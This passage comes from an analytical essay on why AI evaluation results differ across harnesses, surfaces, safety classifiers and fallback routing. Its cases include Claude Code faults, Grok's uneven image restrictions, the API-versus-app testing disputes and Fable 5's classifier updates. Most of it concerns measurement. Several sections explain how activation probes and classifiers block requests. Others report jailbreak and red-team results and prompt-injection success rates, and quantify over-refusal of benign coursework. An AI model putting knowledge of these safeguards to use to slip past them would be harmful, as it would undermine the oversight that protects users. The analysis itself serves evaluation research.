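For a programming assistant, the harness can matter as much as the prompt. The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026, described earlier, are a good test of the surface rule because Anthropic has reported that its API was never affected. The faults were in Claude Code, Cowork and a toolkit for building agents, which all used the same models as the API.

A February benchmark of Opus 4.6, rerun through the API in early April, should have given the same score, apart from chance. A programmer using Opus 4.6 in Claude Code on the same day had a lower default effort and, after leaving a session idle for an hour, an assistant that kept losing its earlier reasoning. It was therefore fair to say that Opus 4.6 had got worse in Claude Code, even though it had not changed in the API.

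A third fault came from one line of the system prompt. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the line for weeks without seeing any harm. It later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and found that on one test this line had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by about 3%. It withdrew the line on April 20. Each model had looked the same with and without the line on Anthropic's first tests, but on this one, by the standard of sameness defined earlier, the two versions would count as the same at a margin of 5% and as different at 2%.

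Some Anthropic employees used versions of Claude Code meant for testing new features, and an unrelated change to the display hid the memory fault in most sessions, even when staff tried the public version. Anthropic later promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build. If a developer can mistake one harness for another, outsiders who write only "tested in Claude Code" give their readers little chance of repeating the test. A report that includes the version number lets readers work out which faults were present, because the memory fault was gone as of version 2.1.101 and all three problems were gone as of version 2.1.116.

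A harness can also improve a result. On ExploitBench, the test of attacks on browser software, a model can earn up to 16 points per attempt for steps toward taking control of the program. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 in two versions of the harness. In the plain version, an attempt ended when the model stopped. In the other, if the model stopped early, the harness sent it a message to keep trying. This raised the average from 11.80 points to 12.61, with the same weights, tasks and limit of 300 turns.

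A customer whose software doesn't encourage the model to continue should expect results closer to the lower score. The higher score is more relevant for estimating what an attacker could do, because any attacker can add an encouraging message. Harnesses are also easy to improve, so a score from one harness is a minimum for what the weights can do, and a better harness may get more from them later.

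### Grok on X and elsewhere

The investigations of Grok mentioned earlier raised the questions of which version xAI had fixed and where it had fixed it. People use Grok through public replies on the social network X, X's website and phone app, a standalone Grok app and website, and an API. After Grok produced sexualized images of women and children, the restrictions of January 2026 took effect in these places at different times.

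On January 9, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), Grok began telling people on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. The standalone app still let anyone generate images for free. TechSpot reported that even on X the limit applied only to public replies. Free users could still edit images on the desktop site, or in the phone app by pressing and holding a picture.

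On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and promised to block users from generating such images where they are illegal. Matthews (2026) noted that the announcement did not mention the separate Grok website. The next day, journalists at The Verge could still make such edits. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a nonprofit research group, told Wired that on Grok.com "we can generate nudity in ways that Grok on X cannot".

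| Surface | After January 9 | After January 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Public replies on X | Images for paying users only | Ban announced on undressing real people |
| X's website and phone app | Image editing still free | Blocks announced where such images are illegal |
| Standalone app and Grok.com | No change | Researchers could still produce nudity |

X's announcement covered Grok on X, so a developer could not have learned from it how xAI's API would behave. Public reports from that month do not establish whether xAI also restricted the API.

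Suppose three people with free accounts tested "Grok" on January 10 with the same photograph and request. The first posted the request publicly on X and was asked to pay. The other two, using the X phone app and the standalone app, could still use the image tools. Someone counting carelessly would record one refusal in three, but the first tester hit a paywall and learned nothing about how the model treats the request, since a paying user might have got the image.

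If Grok on X and Grok.com count as different systems under the surface rule, a company can truthfully report that it has fixed one while people go on using the other. A sensible regulator would name every surface in the complaint and test each one after the fix, rather than treat them all as one model and accept a good result from any of them.

### Whether an API test counts

When a model does badly in a test, developers often answer that the testers used the API, which isn't what the public uses. In a well-known case from the 2024 American election campaign, experts judged how five leading models answered voters' questions (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024, *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*). In a Las Vegas Sun opinion piece, the testers said half the answers were inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 answered that Californians could vote by text message and made up a service for doing so.

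The testers had used the APIs that companies offer to developers. They conceded that the APIs do not always give the same answers as the chatbots, but pointed out that chatbots and other services are built on these APIs. A Meta spokesman told PBS that the findings were "meaningless" because they did not mirror what a person would normally experience with a chatbot.

Meta was right that the test did not measure its consumer chatbot, but calling it "meaningless" goes too far, because an API is also a product. Companies build their own chatbots on it, and a voter who uses one gets answers that depend on both the API and the company's prompt. Meta's spokesman told PBS that these developers should follow its guide to responsible use, but he was not sure whether the guide mentioned elections. The test was therefore relevant to voters, though less so to Meta's own users than a quick reading might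 suggest.

The testers later addressed the objection by testing the apps. For Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI six of the questions that had earlier drawn bad answers. ChatGPT and Claude failed to send users to the trustworthy sites that their makers' policies had promised. Six questions are too few to estimate an error rate, but a single failure disproves a promise that a chatbot will always do something.

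The same dispute came up again in October 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, had sent 120 prompts each to OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o and counted 63 harmful answers from GPT-5 and 52 from GPT-4o. According to Futurism, OpenAI replied that the group had used the API, which does not have all of ChatGPT's safeguards, and that the study did not reflect improvements made to ChatGPT in early October.

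Those are two separate objections, one about the surface and one about the date, and the one about the date has some support. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update to ChatGPT's default model on October 3 cut undesirable responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%. A new test in ChatGPT after that date would have changed both the surface and the model, so a better result would not have shown which objection was correct. On the surface objection, CCDH had already tried ChatGPT itself in September, using the account of a supposed 13-year-old. Its *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes harmful answers that it got there and reported to OpenAI. These examples don't show how often ChatGPT gave harmful answers, but they do show that the app's safeguards did not stop all of them.

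CCDH's director concluded that the newer model was more dangerous, but neither side said much about the statistics. By the formula used earlier, the difference of 9 percentage points between 63 and 52 out of 120 has a standard error of about 6.4, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide in roughly one comparison out of six. The results were weak evidence that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o in either the API or the app, but strong evidence that both models often gave harmful answers through the API.

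### Why testers still use the API

Some recent projects have responded to the developers' objection by testing the app. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, tested six developers' default consumer models before the American elections of November 2026. It used 15 general questions about voting and five prompts per state about past controversies. For States United's *AI and Elections*, testers used a free ChatGPT account and two versions of Google's AI, one in a private browsing session and one in an account with a history of election-skeptic browsing. Under every condition, the services were inconsistent in directing voters to their state's official election website.

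Testing in an app is slow when a test needs thousands of questions. To avoid overloading the services, Wang and colleagues sent no more than 150 questions in three hours. At that pace, running the full 28,659 questions from six of their benchmarks once on one system would take 24 days, and they wanted five runs on each of seven systems, so they used a selection of 858 questions. Kirgis and colleagues had people copy 560 messages by hand. Providers' terms of use may also forbid automated testing in a browser, which can stop a second team from legally repeating the first team's test.

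Apps are also hard to keep constant between tests. Through the API, a tester can choose a dated snapshot, leave out the system prompt and record every setting. This makes it easier for others to check a result, but the more the tester controls, the less the system resembles the one the public uses.

OpenAI has offered API names that follow the model in ChatGPT as it changes. Kirgis and colleagues used two such names, including gpt-5-chat-latest, and still found that the API and the app differed, at least for GPT-4o. One reason may be that ChatGPT could pass sensitive conversations to another model, and nothing indicated that the API did the same. In August 2025, the model behind gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much bad behavior as good in these conversations. By early October, the ratio had reversed. OpenAI's October 3 update could plausibly explain the change, since the name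 follows ChatGPT, but Kirgis and colleagues do not establish the cause.

When auditors can't test the app directly, they can try to build a copy of it from the API. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes when this makes sense. If the auditor doesn't know the underlying model or the system prompt, the copy is unlikely to resemble the real chatbot, so testing it may be pointless. If only the external safeguards are unknown, the copy can still be useful, but not for judging the kinds of answers those safeguards are meant to block. The framework also recommends checking how closely the copy matches the app.

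That check doesn't need the whole test. Take the team from the opening example, which sent 500 requests through the API and found that the system declined 12%. Suppose it picks 100 of them at random and types them into the app on the same day. In nine cases the app declines a request that the API answered, and in two cases it is the other way round. Let $b=9$, $c=2$ and $n=100$. The app's refusal rate on this sample is higher by

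$$d=\frac{b-c}{n}=7\text{ points},\qquad \text{with standard error}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}\approx 3.2\text{ points}.$$

The best estimate for the app on the full list is therefore 19%, with a 95% interval of very roughly 13 to 25%. A hundred requests in the app are enough to show that the API figure probably understates how often the app refuses, but the size of the difference remains uncertain. The team can publish both numbers, and the developer can no longer dismiss the study because nobody tested the app. The correction applies only to requests like those on the list and to the app as it was that day.

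## The same weights with different safety classifiers

A tester can call the same model name on the same surface, with the same system prompt and tools, and still get a different result a month later because the provider has replaced a safety classifier. In July 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier with one that blocked more ordinary programming work. In August, it replaced the biology classifier with one that blocked far fewer health and science questions. The model's name stayed the same, and Anthropic announced no change to the weights.

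### How the classifiers decide

In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes a check on cybersecurity requests that works in two stages. A probe first screens all traffic. A probe is a small calculation on the model's activations. In the simplest kind, engineers use labeled examples to learn a list of numbers $u$ and an offset $c$. The probe then flags a conversation with activations $h$ if

$$u\cdot h + c > t,$$

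where $t$ is a threshold that the engineers choose. This adds very little cost, because the model computes $h$ anyway. Whatever the probe flags as related to cybersecurity goes to a separate language model trained as a classifier, which decides, together with the probe's verdict, whether to block the conversation.

The probe lets most harmless requests skip the slower classifier. Suppose, for illustration, that the probe flags 98% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and that the classifier blocks 97% of the harmful requests it receives and 5% of the harmless ones. Together they block 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95%, of harmful requests and 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, of harmless ones. Adding the classifier greatly reduces false alarms, but a harmful request gets through if either stage misses it.

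A probe works only with the weights whose activations it was trained on. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic ran a public contest to break its safeguards. It applied the same classifier to Opus 4.8 but had to train a new probe for that model. Anthropic therefore calls the contest system similar but not identical to Fable 5's defenses.

Engineers can make a classifier stricter by lowering the score at which it blocks a request. It then catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls this band of blocked requests its "safety margin". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

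In July, Anthropic published the four categories that the cybersecurity classifier learns to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Security tests that imitate an attack | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other available models also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
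| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, analysis of logs | Allow, so most blocks are false positives |

Moving the threshold reduces either missed attacks or false alarms but increases the other, while retraining on better examples can reduce both. A provider can also redefine the categories, which changes what counts as an error. According to Anthropic's July card, Claude Opus 5 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, and the company extended this policy to Fable 5.1 in September. Blocking a request to find flaws in source code may therefore have been intended on Fable 5, but it is a mistake on Fable 5.1.

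### What a classifier does to the measured rates

Let $m$ be the share of a list of harmful requests that the model would help with if no classifier were present, and let $r$ be the share of those that the classifier catches. Help reaches the user only if the model complies and the classifier misses the request, so a tester measures harmful compliance of

$$m(1-r).$$

On a list of harmless requests, let $v$ be the share that the model declines by itself and $q$ the share of the rest that the classifier blocks. The measured over-refusal rate is

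$$v+(1-v)q.$$

In the opening example, two teams sent the same 500 requests and counted 60 and 95 refusals. Suppose the requests were harmless and the provider replaced the classifier between the tests. The table adds a second list of 500 requests, all harmful. All the numbers are invented.

| | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests the model declines by itself | 50 | 50 |
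| Blocks among the other 450 | 10 | 45 |
| Over-refusal rate | 12% | 19% |
| Harmful requests the model would help with | 50 | 50 |
| Of those, caught by the classifier | 45 | 49 |
| Harmful compliance | 1% | 0.2% |

In this example $v$ and $m$ both stay at 10% because the weights have not changed. The new classifier raises $q$ from 2.2% to 10% and $r$ from 90% to 98%. These changes are enough to produce the whole gap between the two teams, and they cut harmful compliance by four fifths.

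Developers usually report the share of all harmful requests that a classifier catches, which is the wrong number for the first formula because $r$ covers only the requests that the model would have helped with. Suppose a classifier catches 98% of the 500 harmful requests and misses 10. If the misses are spread evenly, one falls among the 50 that the model would have helped with, and harmful compliance is 0.2%. If all 10 fall among those 50, it is 2%. The second case is plausible because a request phrased innocently enough to get past the model's training may get past the classifier for the same reason. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers reach the top of its coverage test, but that test counts every harmful example, not only those the model would have helped with.

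*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an independent test of over-refusal from June 2026, put 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark to Fable 5 in Claude Code and, for comparison, to Opus 4.8. Opus answered all of them, while Fable's safeguards blocked 43 (36%), including one on why tall giraffes survive and another on which senses detect chemicals.

| Subject | Questions | Blocked on Fable 5 |
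|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 | 15 |
| Virology | 15 | 11 |
| College chemistry | 15 | 9 |
| College medicine | 15 | 8 |
| Computer security | 15 | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 45 | 0 |

The test is good evidence that the safeguards blocked a lot of ordinary coursework, because the blocks appeared as explicit policy errors and nobody had to interpret the answers. It is weaker evidence for its most striking finding, that the classifier blocked school biology more than virology. With 15 questions in each group, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 15 to 11 about one time in ten. The questions were also the first 15 in each file, not a random sample. According to the write-up, Anthropic could retune the classifier without changing the model, so the rates describe one configuration at one time.

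### Fable 5 from June to August 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9 with what it called the strongest safeguards it had ever applied to a model. In the company's automated test, an attacking model got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of cyberattack tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7, both with their default safeguards. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute had more success, getting answers to single questions about attacks within hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several harmful steps in a row, but they could not reliably get the model to complete long tasks.

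On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

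On June 26 the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again, around 100 of them according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic had put new safeguards in place, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

It returned with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks, in over 99% of cases, the technique that Amazon reported, but concedes that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic therefore raised $r$ for one kind of attack and $q$ for programmers. The 99% figure covers only that technique, not all attacks.

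The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both "extraordinarily strong". This outside support is useful, but it includes no figures and gives both versions the same verdict, so it doesn't show how much the new classifier improved the safeguards. Public testers lacked CAISI's access to both versions. From July 1, the name Fable 5 led to the new classifier, and a researcher who wanted to repeat a June test had no public name for the old one.

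Anthropic changed the biology classifier on August 6. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked so it could release the model for other uses while it worked on a more precise filter. Over several weeks it rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

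| Period | Cybersecurity classifier | Biology classifier |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | Launch version | Launch version, blocking almost all biology |
| June 12 to 30 | No public access | No public access |
| July 1 to August 5 | New version, flagging more harmless coding | No announced change |
| From August 6 | No announced change at that time | New version on Anthropic's own services |

One name therefore covered at least three combinations of classifiers in about two months. How long a result stayed usable depended on its subject. A June figure for refusals of biology questions could well have held until early August, while a June figure for debugging requests went out of date on July 1. Neither update is likely to have affected results on algebra.

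The biology update came to Anthropic's own services first. An edition of Anthropic's help page that mentions September 2026 still lists Amazon Bedrock and the other cloud services as "to follow", with no dates. Two teams testing Fable 5 on August 10, one through Anthropic's API and the other through Bedrock, could have reached different biology classifiers. If the 85% reduction applied evenly to the 43 blocked exam questions, the first team would have seen 6 or 7 blocks and the second might still have seen 43. Anthropic announced the update on August 7, so anyone who tested on August 6 could not have known about it at the time.

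By September, the classifiers may have become more likely to wrongly block questions about computer security than about biology, the reverse of the June result. In the June test, they blocked 43 of 60 questions on biology, chemistry and medicine, and none on computer security. Anthropic now names biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates and charges customers for some blocked biology requests, while it does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked before the model has answered. Exam questions differ from customers' real requests, so the June results and Anthropic's false-positive rates are not directly comparable, but a reader relying on the June test would probably misjudge which subject is more often wrongly blocked.

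### Mercor's test before and after

Mercor, a company that publishes benchmarks of professional work, tested Fable 5 in June and again after the model returned in July. Its APEX-SWE benchmark covers two kinds of software engineering: Integration, where a model must make several services work together, and Observability, where it must find and repair a fault using a running system's logs and other records. APEX-Agents covers professional services. The results come from Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, except for the June total on APEX-SWE, which is the average of the Integration and Observability scores.

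| Benchmark | June | July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, total | 65.5% | 54.8% | −10.7 |
| Integration | 61.33% | 59.33% | −2.0 |
| Observability | 69.67% | 50.33% | −19.3 |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |

The fall in Observability is unlikely to be due to chance. Mercor's percentages are consistent with 300 attempts at each kind of task, for example 100 tasks tried three times each. If all 300 attempts were independent, the formula from the opening section would give a standard error of 4 points for the difference, and the fall is almost five times that. But repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than attempts at separate tasks. Even if the 300 attempts were worth only 100 independent ones, the standard error would be 6.9 points, and a gap this wide would occur by chance in roughly one comparison out of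 200. The fall of 2 points in Integration could easily be due to chance on either calculation.

Mercor calls the result on APEX-Agents statistically flat. Fable 5 solved 246 of 480 tasks in June and 243 in July. These figures must count tasks solved in at least one of several attempts, because 243 out of 480 is 51%, not 43%. The model met an average of 59.2% of the grading criteria both times. If Mercor had made only one attempt per task, the 90% interval for the change would run from a fall of 5.6 points to a rise of 5. Several attempts per task would narrow it. The test rules out a collapse like the one in Observability, but not a small decline.

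The pattern fits the new classifier well. Anthropic had said the classifier would flag more debugging, and the loss was almost all on debugging tasks. A fault in the serving software or a secret change to the weights would more likely have lowered the other scores too, so the steady results on Integration and APEX-Agents are a rough control.

Mercor tested the same model name on the same benchmarks both times, but it could not keep everything else on Anthropic's side the same. Between the two tests, Anthropic also replaced the invisible limits on frontier model development with visible ones, and it may have changed its serving software. A cleaner experiment would have run both classifiers with the same weights on the same day, which only Anthropic or a partner with special access could do. Mercor could have made its own comparison somewhat cleaner by counting the blocked requests in each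 run, but it reports no such count.

A rough calculation shows how many blocks the explanation needs. If every blocked attempt had failed, the classifier would have had to stop about 28% of the Observability attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. But Mercor describes blocked prompts as going to Opus 4.8, which scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE as a whole. If Opus took over entire attempts and did equally well on Observability, it would have had to take over a share $x$ such that

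$$69.67(1-x)+45.3x=50.33,$$

which gives $x\approx 79\%$. That is a lot of blocking for tasks in a category that Anthropic does not mean to block. It is possible, since a long debugging session gives the classifiers many chances to fire, but a switch partway through an attempt may also have disrupted the work. The evidence supports the conclusion that the new classifier caused most of the fall. It leaves open how.

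Later results point the same way. On the leaderboard in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for SWEs*, Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 on Integration by 68.1% to 64.0% but trails it on Observability by 59.0% to 63.5%. Opus 5's safeguards trigger less often, but the two models also have different weights, so this is only weak evidence. The leaderboard also lists Fable 5 at 54.2% on Observability, compared with 50.33% in July. No whole number of successes out of 300 rounds to 54.2%, so Mercor had probably changed the number of attempts, the tasks or the scoring. The 4-point difference could be chance, but anyone comparing the June figure with the leaderboard would be comparing two versions of the test as well as two classifiers.

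Some conclusions from June still held after the update. Fable 5 still ranked first on APEX-SWE in July, 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8. That ranking remained a good reason to choose it, but users could no longer plan around a 70% success rate at debugging.

Organizations other than Mercor also had trouble with the classifiers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 before its June suspension, because the service refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8.

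### Why robustness scores from different cards do not line up

Readers can't tell whether a new classifier in Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards withstands attack better than an old one by comparing the figures in successive system cards, because the company changed the test along with the system. The cards for Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 all describe an automated attacker that may call the target model up to 400 times in one run and can go back and try again after a block, but much else about the tests differs.

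| | June card, Fable 5 | July card, Opus 5 | September card, Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tested by the automated attacker | Fable 5 | An earlier snapshot of Opus 5 | Fable 5.1, plus three older models again |
| Tasks | Short cyberattack tasks | Tasks with an automatic check of success | Two removed and seven added |
| What outside testers mostly attacked | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
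| Work by the testing firm 10a Labs | About 20 hours | About 16 hours | Over 6,700 prompts |

Anthropic lists the changes it made to its automated test for the September card. It isolated the test environment better and added a monitor for escapes from it. It removed two tasks that no longer worked in the new environment and added seven others. It also switched to a newer model for detecting when the attacker had succeeded by cheating, and settled on eight runs per model.

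Any of these changes could alter the score while the safeguards stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker succeeds at 1 task out of 20, or 5%. The testers then remove two tasks it failed and add seven, two of which it can complete. It now succeeds at 3 tasks out of 25, or 12%. A reader who compared the two figures would think the safeguards had become less than half as good.

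Anthropic ran the new test on Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 as well as on Fable 5.1, so comparisons within the September card are fair. They show that Fable 5.1 is about as robust as Fable 5. But by September Fable 5 had a newer cybersecurity classifier than at launch, and Anthropic does not say in its description of the test which version it used. The result therefore does not establish that Fable 5.1 is as robust as the system Anthropic launched in June.

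Anthropic tested the safeguards on an earlier snapshot of Opus 5 and argues in the July card that the results represent the final model because its safeguards "generally operate equivalently across model snapshots". That is plausible for the separate classifier, which reads text, but less obvious for the probe, which reads activations that change with further training. A short comparison of the probe's decisions on both snapshots would settle this.

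The same difficulty affects tests of ordinary harmful requests. For Fable 5 on claude.ai, the harmless response rate is 98.51% in the June card and 99.54% in the September card. The share of harmful answers thus appears to have fallen by more than two thirds, a change far outside the margins of error. Anthropic ran the June test with its classifiers on and the September test with them off, so the improvement must come from something other than the new classifiers, such as a revised system prompt or the "routine evaluation updates" that the September card mentions. In the June card, Anthropic had warned that its figures for Fable 5 were a "point-in-time snapshot" because it updates prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from its models.

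Results also vary with the effort of human testers, so their failure to break the safeguards means little unless we know how hard they tried. The UK AI Security Institute cautioned that the time its testers needed with Fable 5 was not comparable to the time needed with other systems, partly because they had to adapt their methods to longer tasks. Even a minor revision to the safeguards can matter. The testing firm Trajectory Labs had found one successful approach against an earlier version of Fable 5's safeguards, and needed five days to adapt it to the version that Anthropic launched.

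The rating of a successful attack can change even if the test and the system stay the same. Anthropic's proposed severity scale runs from 0 to 4, and the rating depends partly on how much an attack adds to what people can already do with other tools. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. If someone had tricked a model into finding the flaw before any other tool could, the attack would have been severe. Today it would rate 0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. As with a refusal rate, anyone who quotes a severity level has to give its date, but here readers need the date to know what people could already do without the model.

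### Whether safeguards belong to the model

Anthropic treats its classifiers as something placed around a model, with good reason. The classifiers have their own training data, and engineers can put the same one around different models. If classifiers counted as part of the model, Fable 5 would have been three different models by mid-August, and an algebra score from June would need a new label even though no classifier had affected it. Keeping them separate also suits claims about stolen weights, as discussed earlier.

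On the other hand, the public can't use Fable 5 without its classifiers, and some of the most important claims about it would be false if the classifiers were removed. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic says that Fable 5 provides no unique offensive capabilities in cybersecurity. In the same post, it says that Mythos 5, which has the same weights, can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model. Both statements can be true only if "Fable 5" means the weights together with their safeguards.

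The arithmetic of refusals also counts against a sharp division. The over-refusal rate can be written as

$$v+(1-v)q = 1-(1-v)(1-q),$$

and the right-hand side stays the same if $v$ and $q$ trade places. A developer who wants more refusals can train them into the weights, which raises $v$, or retune the classifier, which raises $q$. The user gets the same number of refusals either way, and a tester who counts only refusals cannot tell which of the two the developer did. It would be odd if a published refusal rate described the model in one case and not in the other.

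Defenders of the separation can answer that trained refusals go wherever the weights go, until someone trains them away. A provider can change a classifier overnight, for one subject and on one cloud at a time, as Anthropic did in August. This is a good reason to record $v$ and $q$ separately. API users can partly do so, because a classifier's block comes with its own stop reason, but they cannot learn how the model would have responded to the blocked requests.

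The probe is separate from the model even though it reads the model's activations and is useless with other weights, just as a key can fit only one lock without being part of it. But this dependence means that a provider cannot always carry a safeguard over to new weights unchanged, so results from testing the safeguard on one model may not apply to the next.

Similar cases arise outside Fable 5. The Decoder reports Anthropic's figures for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file hijack a model that is browsing for a user. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.7% of cases without extra protection and in none with a feature that scans incoming data and blocks dangerous actions. Without protection, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in only 0.93% of cases. A developer who builds a browsing tool without that feature might prefer Sonnet, even though the headline figure for Opus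 is zero. Azure's content filters raise the same problem for OpenAI's models.

Under the definition of sameness given earlier, whether a classifier matters depends on the claim, so nobody has to settle what the word "model" covers. A team that publishes a result on refusals, misuse or a benchmark that triggers the classifier needs to state which classifier was active. At present, it can usually do no better than give the date, the platform and the number of blocks. Providers could make this much easier by returning a classifier version with every response, as Anthropic's API already does with the name of the model that answered.

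## When another model answers under the same name

Anthropic's API reports which model answered because it is not always the one the user requested. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, an Opus model may answer instead. The rules of sameness discussed so far are for results that each come from one set of weights, whatever the surrounding setup. With this kind of fallback, two or three sets of weights can contribute to a single benchmark score or conversation. To reproduce the result, a checker has to match all of them and the conditions for switching between them.

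### What happens to a blocked request

By default, Anthropic's apps send a blocked request to an Opus model and tell the user. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, so one flagged message can change which model answers later ones. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to another model by hand.

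The apps now send blocked biology and chemistry requests to Opus 5, while Opus 4.8 still handles blocked requests about cyberattack techniques.

Fallback is off by default on the API. Developers who turn it on can name up to three fallback models or accept Anthropic's default choice for each kind of refusal. Anthropic doesn't publish the default routing for each model, and its recommendations can change, so a tester who wants a repeatable result should name the fallback models.

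Even then, the API returns the original refusal if the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, so the same test can score lower at busy times. Fallback also depends on the host. According to *Fallbacks*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the institute's evaluation program, Inspect, applies the fallback setting only on Anthropic's own API. On the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Inspect ignores the setting and gives a warning. Someone who misses the warning could run the same script on two hosts and get one score with fallback and one without.

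The fallback setting alone could explain the gap between the two teams in the opening example. Suppose both send their 500 harmless requests to Fable on the same day. The model itself declines 50, and the classifier blocks another 45. The team without fallback counts 95 refusals, or 19%. The other team has fallback on, and Opus answers 35 of the 45 blocked requests, so that team counts 60 refusals, or 12%.

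### How routers differ from fallback

When a classifier blocks a request, fallback replaces the model the user chose. A router selects the model in the first place, possibly based on speed, cost or the subject of the conversation.

ChatGPT has had a router since OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The router sent requests that seemed to need more thought to a reasoning model. The Decoder reported that, in the same month, OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and let them see which model had answered by hovering over the Regenerate button.

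In September 2025 OpenAI began testing another router, for sensitive and emotional topics. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in an announcement quoted by Willison (2025) that the router switches models temporarily, message by message, and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. The Decoder pointed out that users otherwise got no notice. Someone testing how ChatGPT handled a user in distress could therefore have received answers from two models in one conversation. The tester could have detected the switches by asking after every message which model was active, but those questions would have become part of the conversation and might have changed the later answers.

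ChatGPT now shows users thinking levels instead of a list of models. In late October 2026, according to AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Models Explained* (2026), GPT-6 Luna answered everyday chats on the Free and Go plans, and GPT-6 Sol answered them on Plus and above. Defaults can differ even between users on the same plan. In ChatGPT Work, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), some Plus and Pro users may see GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort in the default presets where others see GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. When GPT-5.5 was current, OpenAI also let administrators of enterprise accounts redirect automatic reasoning requests to a smaller model.

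"ChatGPT on default settings" is not enough to identify what somebody tested. A report also needs the date, the plan, the thinking level and any model name the app displayed. Without the model name for each answer, a tester can measure only the mixture of models the router chose. Anthropic's API supplies that name, so testers can separate Fable's answers from its fallback's and decide how to score each group.

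### Three ways to score a blocked task

Suppose a benchmark has $n$ tasks and the classifiers block $k$ of them. The requested model passes $c$ tasks without help, and $d$ of the blocked tasks end in a pass after fallback. A tester can count the fallback model's answers, treat every block as a failure, or drop the blocked tasks:

$$S_{\text{fallback}}=\frac{c+d}{n},\qquad S_{\text{failure}}=\frac{c}{n},\qquad S_{\text{dropped}}=\frac{c}{n-k}.$$

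$S_{\text{fallback}}$ measures what a customer with fallback receives, and $S_{\text{failure}}$ measures what an API customer without fallback receives. $S_{\text{dropped}}$ measures only how well the model does on the tasks that the classifiers let through. The fallback model adds $S_{\text{fallback}}-S_{\text{failure}}=d/n$ to the score.

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, found that Fable 5 refused many questions about biology and cybersecurity through the API. It therefore ran its tests with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. With refusals counted as failures, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports, the score was 55.56%, and Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. The difference is

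$$93.18-55.56=37.62\text{ points},$$

so Opus 4.8 supplied about two fifths of the correct answers that appeared under Fable 5's name.

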